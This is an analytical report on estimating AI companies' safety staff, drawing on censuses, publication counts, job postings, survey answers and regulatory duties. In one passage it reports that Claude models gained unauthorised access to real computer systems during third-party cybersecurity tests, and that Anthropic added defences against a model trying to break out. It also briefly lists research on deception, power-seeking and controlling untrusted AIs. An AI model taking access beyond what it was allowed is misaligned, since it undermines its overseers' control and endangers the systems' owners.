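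Stephen McAleese made that broader count in September 2025, updating one he had published in 2022. He listed the organisations he could find, recorded when each began, and estimated how many full-time equivalents (FTE) it had. He listed 70 organisations doing technical work such as alignment, interpretability and evaluation, and the 68 still active had 620 FTE. For non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy, he listed 45 organisations with 489 FTE.

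In his technical list, McAleese estimates 40 full-time equivalents at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 in a new alignment and safety group at Meta. His non-technical list adds 10 people each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind but has no entry for Anthropic. When a reader pointed out that the list covered one company and not others, he agreed to add more companies.

He explained his rule after another reader expressed surprise at the small numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He had included teams working full time on advancing technical safety or interpretability, such as Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. He estimated their size from the companies' research agendas and published output. He accepted that his estimates might be low because the companies had grown quickly. He also acknowledged that his approach left out many other employees who might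 sometimes work on safety, and who together could add considerably to a company's effective total.

The rule excludes most of the jobs that Glass.ai was looking for. An engineer who maintains a filter against bomb recipes writes no research agenda and may never appear on a paper. Moderators, security engineers and people who review product launches may never appear on one either. McAleese's figures are closer to a count of safety researchers than of safety staff, and even for researchers the method only works if they publish. If a company stopped publishing its safety research, its count would fall even if no researchers had left.

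The method works better for small organisations than for large ones. A nonprofit with six people usually lists all six on its website, and nearly all of them work on safety. Google DeepMind has no such page, so McAleese had to infer a group's size from its output. He used Google's AI research tool Gemini Deep Research to find organisations, then visited their websites himself to make the estimates.

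The list has some visible errors. Apart Research appears twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. Each organisation has a single category, so all 40 of Anthropic's people count towards interpretability, although the company also does a lot of alignment research. A researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence objected that only about a quarter of its 25 listed people worked on the governance of very advanced AI. McAleese replied that he had guessed the fraction of relevant staff at such organisations and might have set some too high.

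Another critic thought the overall total was too low, because many people in universities work on AI safety at organisations that do not use the term. He suggested calling it the number of people working at AI safety organisations, and McAleese agreed that this was what he had measured.

The census is more useful for tracking the field over time because the same person made it twice. He estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTE in 2022, and about 600 and 500 in 2025. Part of that increase probably comes from a more thorough search. His 2022 growth curve predicted 484 technical FTE for 2025, 22 percent below what he found, and a longer list of organisations could explain some of the gap. The field almost certainly grew but may not have doubled.

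### Why the figures for OpenAI differ thirteenfold

Several people have given safety headcounts for OpenAI since 2022, each counting a different group. McAleese's figure is 15 and Kolter's is 200.

| Date | Who gave the figure | Group counted | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | an OpenAI employee | alignment research | 30 |
| About late 2023 | Jan Leike, co-leader of Superalignment | Superalignment team | about 20 |
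| Early 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo, former employee | people working on AGI safety | about 30 |
| August 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo | those of the 30 still at OpenAI | about 16 |
| September 2025 | Stephen McAleese | technical safety research | 15 FTE |
| 2026 | Zico Kolter, board member | all safety groups | about 200 |

Headcount growth explains little of the difference. McAleese's curve for technical staff rises by 21 percent a year, which would increase a safety research headcount of 15 to 18 after twelve months. OpenAI has been growing faster than that, and Intelligibberish reports that it plans to go from about 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of 2026. Even if safety research grew in the same proportion, 15 would become only 27.

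Part-time work also explains little of the gap between the two estimates. Kolter listed dedicated groups and McAleese counted dedicated teams, so both left out product engineers who spend a month on a safety problem. The units differ slightly, since Kolter seems to have counted people and McAleese counted full-time equivalents (FTE). If 40 of Kolter's 200 people spent half their time on other work, his figure would fall to 180 FTE, and the ratio of his estimate to McAleese's would fall from 13.3 to 12.

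The definition matters far more. Kolter included people who build guardrails, write rules for the model's behaviour and carry out investigations, most of whom McAleese's rule leaves out. Kolter gave no numbers for the separate teams, so the size of this effect is a guess. If a quarter of the 200 did the kind of research McAleese was counting, there would have been 50 of them in 2026, still nearly three times the 18 that McAleese's figure would have grown to.

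On those assumptions, the thirteenfold gap breaks down into a factor of four for the definition, 1.2 for the date and about 2.8 for error in McAleese's estimate. The error is smaller if fewer of the 200 are researchers than assumed, and it disappears if only 18 are. But it seems unlikely that 91 percent of OpenAI's safety staff do something other than research. OpenAI named eight subteams and projects when the Future of Life Institute asked about its technical safety research, and 18 people would be barely two for each. McAleese's estimate of 15 is probably too low even by his own rule, but by much less than a factor of thirteen.

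The gap is smaller at Anthropic, where Glass.ai's estimate of 119 is about three times McAleese's 40, though the two were made only six months apart. Because the ratio varies by company, no single multiplier can correct all of McAleese's figures.

At Google DeepMind, the two kinds of count may not conflict, because McAleese's 30 and the 90 people on the responsibility team may be mostly different people. His example of a team that qualified was the interpretability team, and much of the responsibility team's work, such as product ethics and studies of chatbot users, falls outside his rule. The combined total would be 120 if nobody was in both groups and nobody was missing from either.

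### Kokotajlo's "nearly half"

Daniel Kokotajlo's 2024 figures raise a different problem, because he defined the group he was counting. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman 2024), published in Fortune, reported his count that 16 of about 30 people remained, which means about 14, or 47 percent, had left. The article names ten people who left, including Leike, Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman. An OpenAI spokesperson defended the company's safety record in general terms but did not give a different number.

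Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI for about two years and knew who did what, which a LinkedIn search can't reliably show. The departures are also easy to confirm, because most of these people were known by name in the field. The figure of 30 is weaker because it includes only people concerned with future, very capable systems, and Goldman notes that other OpenAI staff worked on the safety of current models. Leike had described the safety work outside Superalignment as broad, but mostly training on human feedback and other everyday measures that were easy to justify commercially.

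If OpenAI had 100 safety staff in early 2024 under a wider definition, the 14 departures would be 14 percent of the group. Some of the 70 people added by the wider definition would presumably have left as well, and if one in ten did, the share would be 21 percent. The same resignations could therefore be reported as "nearly half" or "about a fifth" of safety staff, depending on the definition.

In a group this small, each person accounts for about three percentage points, so doubtful cases matter too. Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and Schulman was one of its founders, and both had duties besides safety. Excluding them leaves 12 departures from 28 people, or 43 percent. It is also unclear whether Kokotajlo counted himself, since he had worked on governance and left in April of the same year.

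The fraction also measures how many of the original researchers left, not how much the safety effort shrank. If OpenAI had hired ten AGI safety researchers over the same months, the number working on the subject would have fallen from 30 to 26, or 13 percent, even though nearly half of the original group had left. Kokotajlo told Goldman that some of those who remained had moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects. Kolter made a similar point in 2026 about research from the dissolved Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams.

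The claim is still informative as history. A group that loses close to half its members within months has usually lost much of its experience, even if the company replaces them all. Kokotajlo thought people were leaving individually because they had given up. His figures fit that explanation but do not show that OpenAI's safety staff as a whole had halved.

### Claims that hold under every counting rule

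The best-supported conclusion is that most people at these companies do not work on safety. If half of the 11,000 did, Glass.ai would have found only about one in fifteen of those working on safety. No definition discussed so far would include close to half the staff, apart from Musk's view that safety is everyone's job.

The exact percentage is unreliable. McAleese's 85 technical FTE at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would be 0.8 percent of the 11,000, while Glass.ai's count gives 3.4 percent. Anthropic believes its number is materially higher than 119, and adding security staff or model trainers whom Glass.ai missed would raise the share further. "Less than 5 percent" is therefore a reasonable description of the people outsiders can identify as full-time safety staff, but it may be too low if everyone who does safety work is counted.

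Rankings of the companies also depend on which estimates are used. McAleese's list puts Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, 40 to 15, but combining Glass.ai's figure for Anthropic (119) with Kolter's for OpenAI (200) reverses the order. With those two figures, Anthropic has the larger share of staff in safety only if it had fewer than about 2,700 employees in March 2026. Ranking xAI last is somewhat safer, because McAleese did not list it, Mentat gives it two or three people, and the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. All three rely on public information, though, so xAI could have safety staff whom none of them found.

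A claim that the share of safety staff is rising or falling requires counts made by the same rule at two dates. Glass.ai's figure is for March 2026 only, and the six figures for OpenAI in the table describe five different groups. OpenAI's hiring plan can at least be used to check future changes. At 8,000 employees, the company would need about 356 safety staff by Kolter's definition to keep the share at 4.4 percent. If it still had 200, the share would be 2.5 percent.

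## Counting research papers and job advertisements

Outsiders rarely see a company's staff list, but they can read its published papers and job advertisements. Researchers can sort these by subject, regardless of the team's name. The result is usually a share, such as the fraction of a company's papers that concern safety. Most recent studies use a language model to decide which papers qualify.

### Publications from three companies

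Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected the titles and dates of 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. The OpenAI posts go back to 2016, the Anthropic posts go back to 2021, and the index starts in 2023. Finke used Google's Gemini Flash 3 to estimate the probability that each title was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve to each company's results to estimate how its share of safety research changed over time.

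Finke plotted the shares as curves without quoting percentages. OpenAI's share was rising and DeepMind's was rising slightly, while Anthropic's showed a "very robust downwards trend". Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from its work around 2023, and that someone judging only by recent output might rank it level with OpenAI.

The comparison between companies is weak because Finke's 90 percent confidence intervals overlap or nearly overlap. Each company published few posts per year. Anthropic's 86 posts over five years average about 17 a year. With 17 posts and a true share of one half, the observed share would usually fall between 30 and 70 percent. OpenAI's 59 posts over ten years average about six a year, and with the same true share, the range would be roughly 16 to 84 percent. Fitting a curve narrows these ranges by using the neighbouring years,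 but only if the share changes smoothly.

Rounding adds another error. If the model assigned each of ten titles a 40 percent chance of being about safety, the expected number of safety posts would be about four, but Finke's method would count none.

Finke warned most strongly against comparing DeepMind with the other two. Adding a paper to an index takes much less deliberation than posting on the company's website, so DeepMind's share is probably a better measure of how its researchers spend their time than the others' shares are. OpenAI also seems to set a higher bar for a blog post than Anthropic does. In all three counts, a short note by two people counts as much as a year's work by thirty. Finke suggested using preprints (papers that researchers post online before peer review) and weighting them by the number of authors.

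Readers raised further objections when Finke posted the study on the forum LessWrong as *How much of AI labs research is safety*. One pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on its alignment blog, which Finke's program seemed to have missed, and supplied 15 examples compiled by Claude. If half of the 86 posts Finke found were about safety, adding those 15 would raise Anthropic's safety share to 57 percent. Most of the examples seem to date from 2024 and 2025, so including them would also flatten the decline. Finke agreed to add the blog in a second version.

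Another reader objected that DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its Gemini models, which lowers the share of its papers that are about safety. None of the three companies publishes most of its research on making language models more capable. The reader thought the important question was how much of the work on the most advanced language models concerns safety, and that no one could answer it from public data. Finke had expected companies to publish successful results after about six months, but the reader replied that the leading companies rarely share research that improves their best models, though many still publish commercially useful safety work.

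This is the most damaging objection, because a change in what a company publishes can look like a change in what it does. Suppose a company runs 100 research projects a year, 20 of them on safety. In the first year it publishes half of the safety projects and a tenth of the others, so 10 of its 18 papers, or 56 percent, are on safety. In the second year it still publishes half of the safety projects but a quarter of the others, and the share falls to 10 out of 30, or 33 percent, though its research has not changed. Something like this may have happened at Anthropic, where Finke suggests that the people who build products such as Claude Code, its programming tool, may have started to publish more.

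One reader rejected the whole exercise, arguing that none of the companies does safety work that could prevent human extinction. That is a very strict version of counting by effect, and it would put all three shares at zero.

### The 2024 mapping

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) asked the narrower question of which kinds of safety research the same three companies publish. They searched company websites and a preprint server for papers from January 2022 to July 2024. They kept papers that a company had published on its website or whose first author worked there, provided the research also helped with developing AI systems unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. They read the titles and abstracts of the 80 remaining papers and put each paper in the one category that fitted best.

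| Approach | What the researchers try to do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | train models better on people's judgements, even when people struggle to judge the answers | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | translate a model's numbers into concepts that people understand | 19 |
| Robustness | keep a model reliable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | test for dangerous capabilities or tendencies | 9 |
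| Power-seeking tendencies | measure and reduce a model's attempts to gain power or resources | 3 |
| Honest AI | make a model report its beliefs and reasoning accurately | 3 |
| Safety by design | develop kinds of AI that would be safer from the start | 2 |
| Unlearning | remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | build simple models with faults such as deception in order to study them | 1 |
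| Multi-agent safety | reduce risks from AI systems interacting with one another | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | limit the harm that a misaligned model could do | 0 |

Human feedback is the largest category and the hardest to classify as safety work. Without it, 49 papers remain, and interpretability becomes the largest group at 39 percent. Delaney and colleagues also excluded some related work. They counted unlearning that removes knowledge of bioweapons, but not unlearning that removes a person's private data or work on protecting models against theft. Because they collected only safety papers, their figures can't show what share of a company's research concerns safety.

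Delaney and colleagues explain that the count of zero for multi-agent safety is misleading. DeepMind had a team working on game theory and multi-agent systems, and it had published Melting Pot, a set of tests for tendencies such as cooperation between AI systems. The count excluded such papers for reasons like a first author from another institution or a title without any of the search terms. An earlier version of the mapping had also left out other relevant papers because of faulty code, and was corrected in September 2024. The corrected text still seems to include a figure from the old count, since it lists Anthropic as having 12 of 17 interpretability papers when the category has 19.

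The order of the table also depends partly on what companies can safely publish. A paper on interpretability reveals little, but one on defending a model may help people who want to attack it. Delaney and colleagues therefore suspected that companies did more robustness research than the ten papers suggest. They tried to correct for secrecy by considering how each kind of research would help each company improve its reputation, meet regulations or make its products more useful. They expected model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design to stay neglected without outside money. This now looks doubtful for model organisms at Anthropic, whose alignment blog has since published several posts on deliberately misaligned models, including some in the reader's list of 15.

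### Later counts of papers

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is the closest successor and is broader in almost every respect. It adds papers from OpenAlex, an open database of research, to the 2024 dataset and covers five companies, including Meta and Microsoft, and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. It also counts research on the safety and reliability of products already in use. The researchers used OpenAI's o3-mini to help classify the papers.

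The study lists 383 safety and reliability papers from the companies and 2,157 papers on generative AI. If the 2,157 include the safety papers, the companies' safety share is 18 percent. But the study's overall total of 9,439 papers is correct only if the safety papers are counted separately, which makes the share 15 percent. The universities' share is 13 percent on the first reading and 12 percent on the second. On either reading, the companies devoted a slightly larger share of their published research to safety than the universities did.

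Strauss and colleagues were more interested in the subjects that the companies had left out. Only 4 percent of the companies' papers dealt with risks of deployed products such as persuasion, misinformation, or medical and financial use, and research on ethics and bias now came only from the universities. These findings don't measure how much unpublished work the companies do on these subjects. Anthropic's Safeguards team, for example, tests models for bias before each release, but those tests need not lead to a research paper.

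Counts also differ in how they treat papers with authors from several institutions. Strauss and colleagues divided the credit, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, gave OpenAI half a paper. This reduced their sample by about two-fifths. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 analysis on LessWrong, counts 42 safety papers from Google DeepMind if its own staff must have led the work, and 107 if one author from the company is enough. Under the looser rule, it counts 74 from OpenAI and 51 from Anthropic.

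That analysis covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by the three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety papers, and their share rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026. The model classified work on truthfulness, reliability and fairness separately, so its definition of safety is much narrower than the one Strauss and colleagues used. Most of the growth came from outside the established safety organisations and their funders, which were involved in 5 of the 9 safety papers in 2019 but only 150 of the 954 that the analysis could check in 2026. The rising share of safety papers at conferences is therefore little evidence about the AI companies.

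The ranking by company is no more reliable. The analysis leaves out preprints, workshop papers and blog posts, so it would undercount Anthropic's work most if the company publishes mainly on its own websites. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex and had to collect them from the company's site.

The meaning of "safety paper" has changed too. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), interpretability and related work, which tries to understand models, fell from 55.9 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5 percent in 2025. Work on attacking or constraining models, which includes robustness, defences, capability control and the study of threats, rose from 18 to 60 percent. A company could have published ten safety papers in each of those years while replacing basic research with jailbreak defences, and a count of its papers would not show the change.

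### Safety papers that measure ability

All these counts rely on a paper's title or abstract to decide whether it is about safety. The "safetywashing" study by Ren and colleagues gives a reason to doubt this method, because it found that many safety benchmarks, including tests of human preference, overlap with measures of ability.

As with the preference tests, they compared the models' ranking on each benchmark with their ranking by ability. The ability score came from principal component analysis, which finds the weighting of the ability tests that best separates the models. This score captured about 71 percent of the variation. They set up the safety scores so that higher always meant safer, so a negative correlation means that models with higher ability scores tended to do worse on safety.

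| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | questions about long texts, used in research on supervising very capable models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| GPQA | graduate-level science questions, also used in research on supervision | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | unequal treatment by age, gender and race | 33.2% |
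| TAP | resisting jailbreaks written by another model | −42.8% |
| MACHIAVELLI | avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | lacking knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks examined were closely tied to model ability, so a company could raise them by training a larger model. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, predicted the scores about as well as ability did. For TruthfulQA, the correlation between scores and compute was 83.1 percent.

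Small choices in a measurement can matter as much as the subject. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Among the chat models, calibration had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy when measured by the commonly used Brier score, because that score also rewards right answers. The correlation was 20.1 percent under a measure that isolates the gap between confidence and accuracy. Two papers on calibration could therefore both look like safety research, even though only one measures something that doesn't improve simply because models get better.

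Ren and colleagues give three reasons why capabilities research gets labelled as safety: public relations, researchers who describe their work as safety to please funders, and "safety by association". In the third case, people assume that work from a safety team or a well-known safety researcher is about safety, even if they would see the same work from others as ordinary capabilities research. This causes the most trouble for anyone counting papers, because a team's name can influence whether an abstract describes the work as safety. Ren and colleagues also criticise Google DeepMind for reporting better results on part of a bias benchmark, BBQ, as a safety gain. That part supplies all the facts needed for the answer, so it mostly tests reading comprehension, and scores on it had a 76.8 percent correlation with general ability.

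The study's models ranged from a tiny version of Alibaba's Qwen to the much larger Mixtral 8x22B, and this wide spread of ability probably makes the correlations higher than they would be among models of similar ability. Ren and colleagues recognise that testing a safety method on a single model, before and after a change, would help, but they expect people to stop doing this once a benchmark becomes popular. They therefore want every new safety benchmark to come with its correlation with ability.

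The share of papers counted as safety research is therefore probably too high as a measure of progress specific to safety. It is unclear by how much, because Ren and colleagues studied benchmarks, and some of the research in the 2024 mapping, such as interpretability, had no established benchmark for them to test.

### Job advertisements

Research papers cover finished work, often completed a year or more earlier, while job advertisements describe what a company wants someone to do next. The advertisements also cover work on filters, investigations and rule enforcement, which seldom leads to papers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, keeps a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job postings, according to its page *Leading AI companies*.

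In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, written for Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) analysed job openings in early March 2026. Over the previous year, sales and related jobs had grown from 17 to 31 percent of openings at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI. Research made up 12 percent at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI. They give no figure for safety jobs, only some of which would count as research.

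The growth in sales jobs can lower the share of openings that are for safety work. At Anthropic, non-sales jobs fell from 83 to 69 percent of openings. If safety jobs had stayed at the same fraction of non-sales openings, a safety share of 10 percent would have dropped to about 8 percent. A critic could report this drop as a retreat from safety, though the company might be advertising more safety jobs than before.

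The unsigned website *What frontier AI labs are actually building* classified job descriptions from 25 companies in May 2026. It put 18 of Anthropic's openings, about 4 percent, under "Safety & Alignment". Adding legal jobs and trust and safety jobs brings the total to 91, or 21 percent. At OpenAI it counted 58 trust and safety jobs, about 9 percent of openings when calculated from the site's other figures. The site chose these categories, so the percentages don't show which jobs the companies classify as safety.

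Reading the job descriptions would remove some legal jobs from Anthropic's count of 91, since Denain and Hutcheson found three legal openings there just for negotiating data-centre contracts. It would also add the safety jobs that Anthropic, like OpenAI, lists under other departments. Titles alone would help more at Anthropic than at most companies. A spokesperson told Axios that Anthropic's titles for misuse jobs name the exact harm to attract the right candidates, so an analyst for chemicals and explosives is easy to recognise as safety staff if the search isn't limited to the word "safety".

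Readers can also reach quite different conclusions about the same company's hiring. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* is a newsletter post based on a review of the careers pages of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, done with Anthropic's programming tool. It describes Anthropic's safety hiring as mostly Safeguards and OpenAI's as traditional security. Some definitions of safety staff include security staff and others don't, so a reader could conclude from the post that OpenAI was hiring many safety people or hardly any.

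*Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, reported in 2025 that there had been fewer safety-relevant openings at OpenAI over the past year and more at Google DeepMind, based on what the non-profit had seen. The non-profit's job board aims to list only jobs useful for a career reducing the largest risks, which excludes most moderators. Finke's curve for OpenAI rose over a span of years that includes this period. Both trends could be real, since the people who wrote the papers in 2025 may have joined long before, and a company stops advertising safety jobs once it has filled them.

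Denain and Hutcheson warn that one advertisement may lead to ten hires or to none, and that 20 openings may belong to a large, growing team or to one that doesn't exist yet. How long a job stays open also matters. If a company hired ten safety specialists and ten salespeople every month, but took six months to find each specialist and two to find each salesperson, its careers page would show about 60 safety jobs and 20 sales jobs on any given day. Safety specialists, such as experts on nerve agents, are presumably harder to find than salespeople, so a count from a single day probably overstates safety hiring.

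A daily archive reduces this problem because a researcher can count each advertisement once, on the day it appears. The archive also records when an advertisement disappears, but not whether the company filled the job or gave up on it.

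## What companies disclose and what the law asks of them

Outsiders can also ask the companies how many safety staff they have. On 20 April 2026 the Future of Life Institute emailed a survey to the nine developers in its index. The published version has 34 questions: 16 about whistleblowing, six about testing by outsiders, three about how companies use their own models internally, and nine about safety practices, frameworks and teams. Only one of the last nine is about staff. The others cover, for example, whether the company released the same version of a model that it had tested, and whether it has a plan for keeping AGI under control.

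### The survey's question about staff

The question covers teams that work mainly on technical AI safety research, such as interpretability, dangerous-capability evaluation, alignment testing and the control of untrusted AIs. For each team, the company should give the approximate number of researchers and research engineers in full-time equivalents, counting each person once, under their main team.

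This definition goes by task and covers only technical staff in dedicated teams. It leaves out moderators, policy writers, and product engineers who spend part of their time on safety. It is less clear about product work. Most of the institute's examples are long-range research, but the product-safety work that companies had to list separately includes training on human feedback. At the invented company, a manager who counted only alignment, interpretability and evaluation would report 100 people. Adding the safeguards engineers would bring the total to 200, and adding the model trainers would bring it to 500, because the rule assigns all of a person's time to their main team.

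Five companies returned the survey.

| Company | Teams named | Product safety separated from longer-range research | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | alignment science, interpretability, frontier red team, safeguards, "and more" | no | no number |
| OpenAI | Safety Systems and Alignment, with eight subteams or projects | no | no number |
| Google DeepMind | blank | blank | blank |
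| Meta | Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment; AI Security | no | no number |
| Z.ai | Safety Center | yes, all product safety | 10+ |

Anthropic's answer to the survey shows the problem with not separating researchers from rule-writers. Its entry for safeguards links to one page about the Safeguards Research Team and another about the whole Safeguards organisation, so the word covers both groups.

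Z.ai also answered for the December 2025 edition, but it counted different teams. It told the Future of Life Institute that 20 to 30 people worked across its evaluation, safety and post-training teams, and preferred not to describe the teams' missions. Six months later it reported "10+" for the Safety Center alone. That figure leaves out at least the post-training team, whose work would normally include training on human feedback, and it has no upper limit. The apparent cut of half or more in safety staff may therefore only reflect the different count.

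OpenAI's list also changed, from seven entries in December 2025 to eight in 2026. The new entry was Preparedness, a team that had existed since 2023, so the list seems to be a selection of projects and not a complete record of teams.

Google DeepMind left the staff question blank in both editions. xAI returned the survey in 2025 but also left this question blank, so outsiders lost no information on this point when it didn't return the 2026 survey. A blank could also be an editing mistake. In the 2026 edition, the answer printed under OpenAI's name to the question about changes to a tested model is the same as Google DeepMind's and refers to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two blanks make such a mistake less likely in Google DeepMind's case.

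Companies had reasons to say little. The institute let them skip questions, asked them not to share confidential information and told them it would publish every answer. Candour about staffing did not obviously improve a company's grade either, as Z.ai received a D- overall and Anthropic, which gave no staffing number, received the highest grade, a C+.

Another question, which bears indirectly on staffing, asks whether the company has a written emergency plan with a named incident commander and staff on duty around the clock. Z.ai ticked that option and the four other emergency measures on the list. OpenAI described response leads and on-call rotas in its own words without ticking anything, and Anthropic referred the institute to its published documents. A duty roster is harder to inflate than a headcount, because someone has to work each shift, but the institute acknowledges that it can't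 verify the companies' claims.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to use 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then for superalignment work over four years. Researchers need computing power to train and test models, and a company could otherwise use the same machines to improve its products, so the share it sets aside is a good measure of what it gives up. That share can also differ widely from the share of staff. The Superalignment team, for example, had only about 20 people.

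Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received that share, according to people familiar with its work. According to Quartz's summary, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and the team's computing budget never came close to 20 percent. The sources were anonymous and spoke around the time the team's two leaders resigned, so they may have been angry with the company. But their claim is specific, and OpenAI could refute it by publishing the team's budget.

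The wording of the promise leaves some room for dispute, because "20 percent" could refer to the computing power OpenAI had already secured by July 2023 or to everything it owned over the next four years. Suppose it had secured 100 machines by that date and used them in the first year, with its total doubling every year after that. Under the first reading, it promised 20 machines for four years, or 80 machine-years. Under the second, it promised 20 machines in the first year, then 40, 80 and 160, or 300 machine-years. OpenAI's total over the period would be 1,500 machine-years, so the first reading would amount to only about 5 percent of its computing power.

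That ambiguity does not explain the reported shortfall. On either reading, the team should have had about 20 of the 100 machines in its first year, and OpenAI dissolved it after roughly ten months. A better defence is that a four-year promise allows for a slow start. Some of the "secured" machines may not have arrived yet, and the 20 researchers may have needed time to design experiments large enough to use a fifth of the company's computers. But OpenAI reportedly turned down some of the team's requests, which would be unusual if the team couldn't use its allowance.

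Whether OpenAI kept the promise also depended on what it counted as alignment. If it had included the computing power used to train models on human feedback, it could have reported a much higher share for alignment without giving the Superalignment researchers any of it. It is unclear whether the rest of the promise passed to the people who continued their work after May 2024.

In its 2026 survey answers to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI reported that the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit connected with the company, had made an initial commitment of $25 billion to health, including curing disease, and to "AI resilience", which includes independent testing, industry standards and safety research. In March 2026 the Foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion of this within a year. OpenAI did not say how the money would be divided between the two areas. Most of it could go to medicine,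 and grants to outside researchers would not add anyone to the company's own safety teams.

### Anthropic's 150 engineers

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic published it on 31 August, a month after disclosing that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, so a hasty reader could take the move as the company's response. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented it that way, reporting that the company "is seconding" 150 engineers to focus mainly on security.

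Anthropic's security team began the effort in early April, almost four months before the disclosure, because the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Each reassigned team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. By the time the figure appeared, most of the 150 had presumably gone back to building products.

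Even so, the reassignment could have more than doubled a count of Anthropic's safety staff. Glass.ai counted 119 in March. Adding the 150 engineers would have raised that to 269 in April, without the company hiring anyone, and the total would have dropped again by summer. If all 150 spent three months on the work, they contributed about 38 full-time equivalents over the year. A search of job titles would probably have missed them all, since people on loan seldom change their titles.

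Whether the 150 engineers were doing safety work depends on the definition. Reliability usually means keeping a service running, which any software company does for its customers. Anthropic did not say how many of the 150 worked on each of the three subjects. If each had a third, only 50 worked on security, and the definition by purpose would exclude even them. Anthropic also moved researchers from pretraining and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security. They have a stronger claim to be counted, but the company did not say how many there were.

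Anthropic says that, as a result of the effort, fewer people and automated accounts have standing access to model weights and customer data, and its computing clusters now block outgoing traffic unless someone allows it. Internal services must also verify one another's identity before communicating. These measures protect against theft and against a model that tries to break out. But Anthropic acknowledges that the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. The access it disclosed in July happened in a test environment belonging to a third party, which had left the internet connected by mistake. The company concluded that its internal security had not contributed to these incidents.

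Anthropic's product teams paused work on most new features in the meantime. This is better evidence of the company's priorities, because a company that cared only about sales would be reluctant to do it. However, customers also benefit from a secure and reliable service.

### Duties defined by task

The European Union and several American states have begun to set duties for AI developers, and they define those duties by what a company must do, regardless of what it calls its teams. The table covers documents that the Future of Life Institute compared with company practice. It is based on the institute's summaries, which cover only the provisions most relevant to its index.

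| Document | Force | Must a company name who is responsible? | Must it fund the work? | Must it publish staffing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | voluntary, supports compliance with the AI Act | yes, within the company | yes, with "appropriate" resources | no |
| California's SB 53 | state law | no | no | no |
| New York's RAISE Act | state law | no | no | no |
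| Illinois's SB 315 | passed by the state legislature in 2026 | no | no | no |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, 2024 | voluntary | yes, by assigning roles | yes, with "sufficient" resources | no |
| Chinese AI security and safety commitments | voluntary | yes, a leader | indirectly, by setting up specialised teams | no |

The EU Code is the most detailed about roles. Under Measure 8.1, a company that signs it agrees to define and document who at each level of the organisation is responsible for systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. A board committee or an independent body must oversee the work, and at least one member of the management must support and monitor it. Someone, such as the head of internal audit, must check that the process is adequate and report to the board. Other staff are responsible for individual risks. The company must fill these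 roles, but it can put the people in any department and give their teams any name.

Under Measure 8.2, the people with these responsibilities should have appropriate staff, money, computing power and access to information. Access to information matters because even a large team can learn too late what the model developers are doing. Google's responsibility team worried that moving to global affairs would let it see less of Gemini's development. If Google had given the team's testers responsibilities under Measure 8.1, cutting off their access would be hard to reconcile with Measure 8.2.

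However, "appropriate" is a weak standard. The Code sets no ratio, so a regulator who found 40 evaluators at the invented company would have nothing to compare that number with. Whether 40 is enough depends on how many models the company releases, how dangerous they are and how long each test takes. OpenAI's promise to Superalignment did include a number, but no regulator could enforce it. The Code links its commitment to a law, but it might not have helped Superalignment even with a number, because that team was preparing for systems that did not exist yet and the Code's duties concern the company's own models.

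Signatories must also keep records of their main decisions about risk for at least ten years and show them to the EU's AI Office on request. European officials could therefore learn who holds each role while the public does not. The Code binds only companies that sign it, and in December 2025 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to do so.

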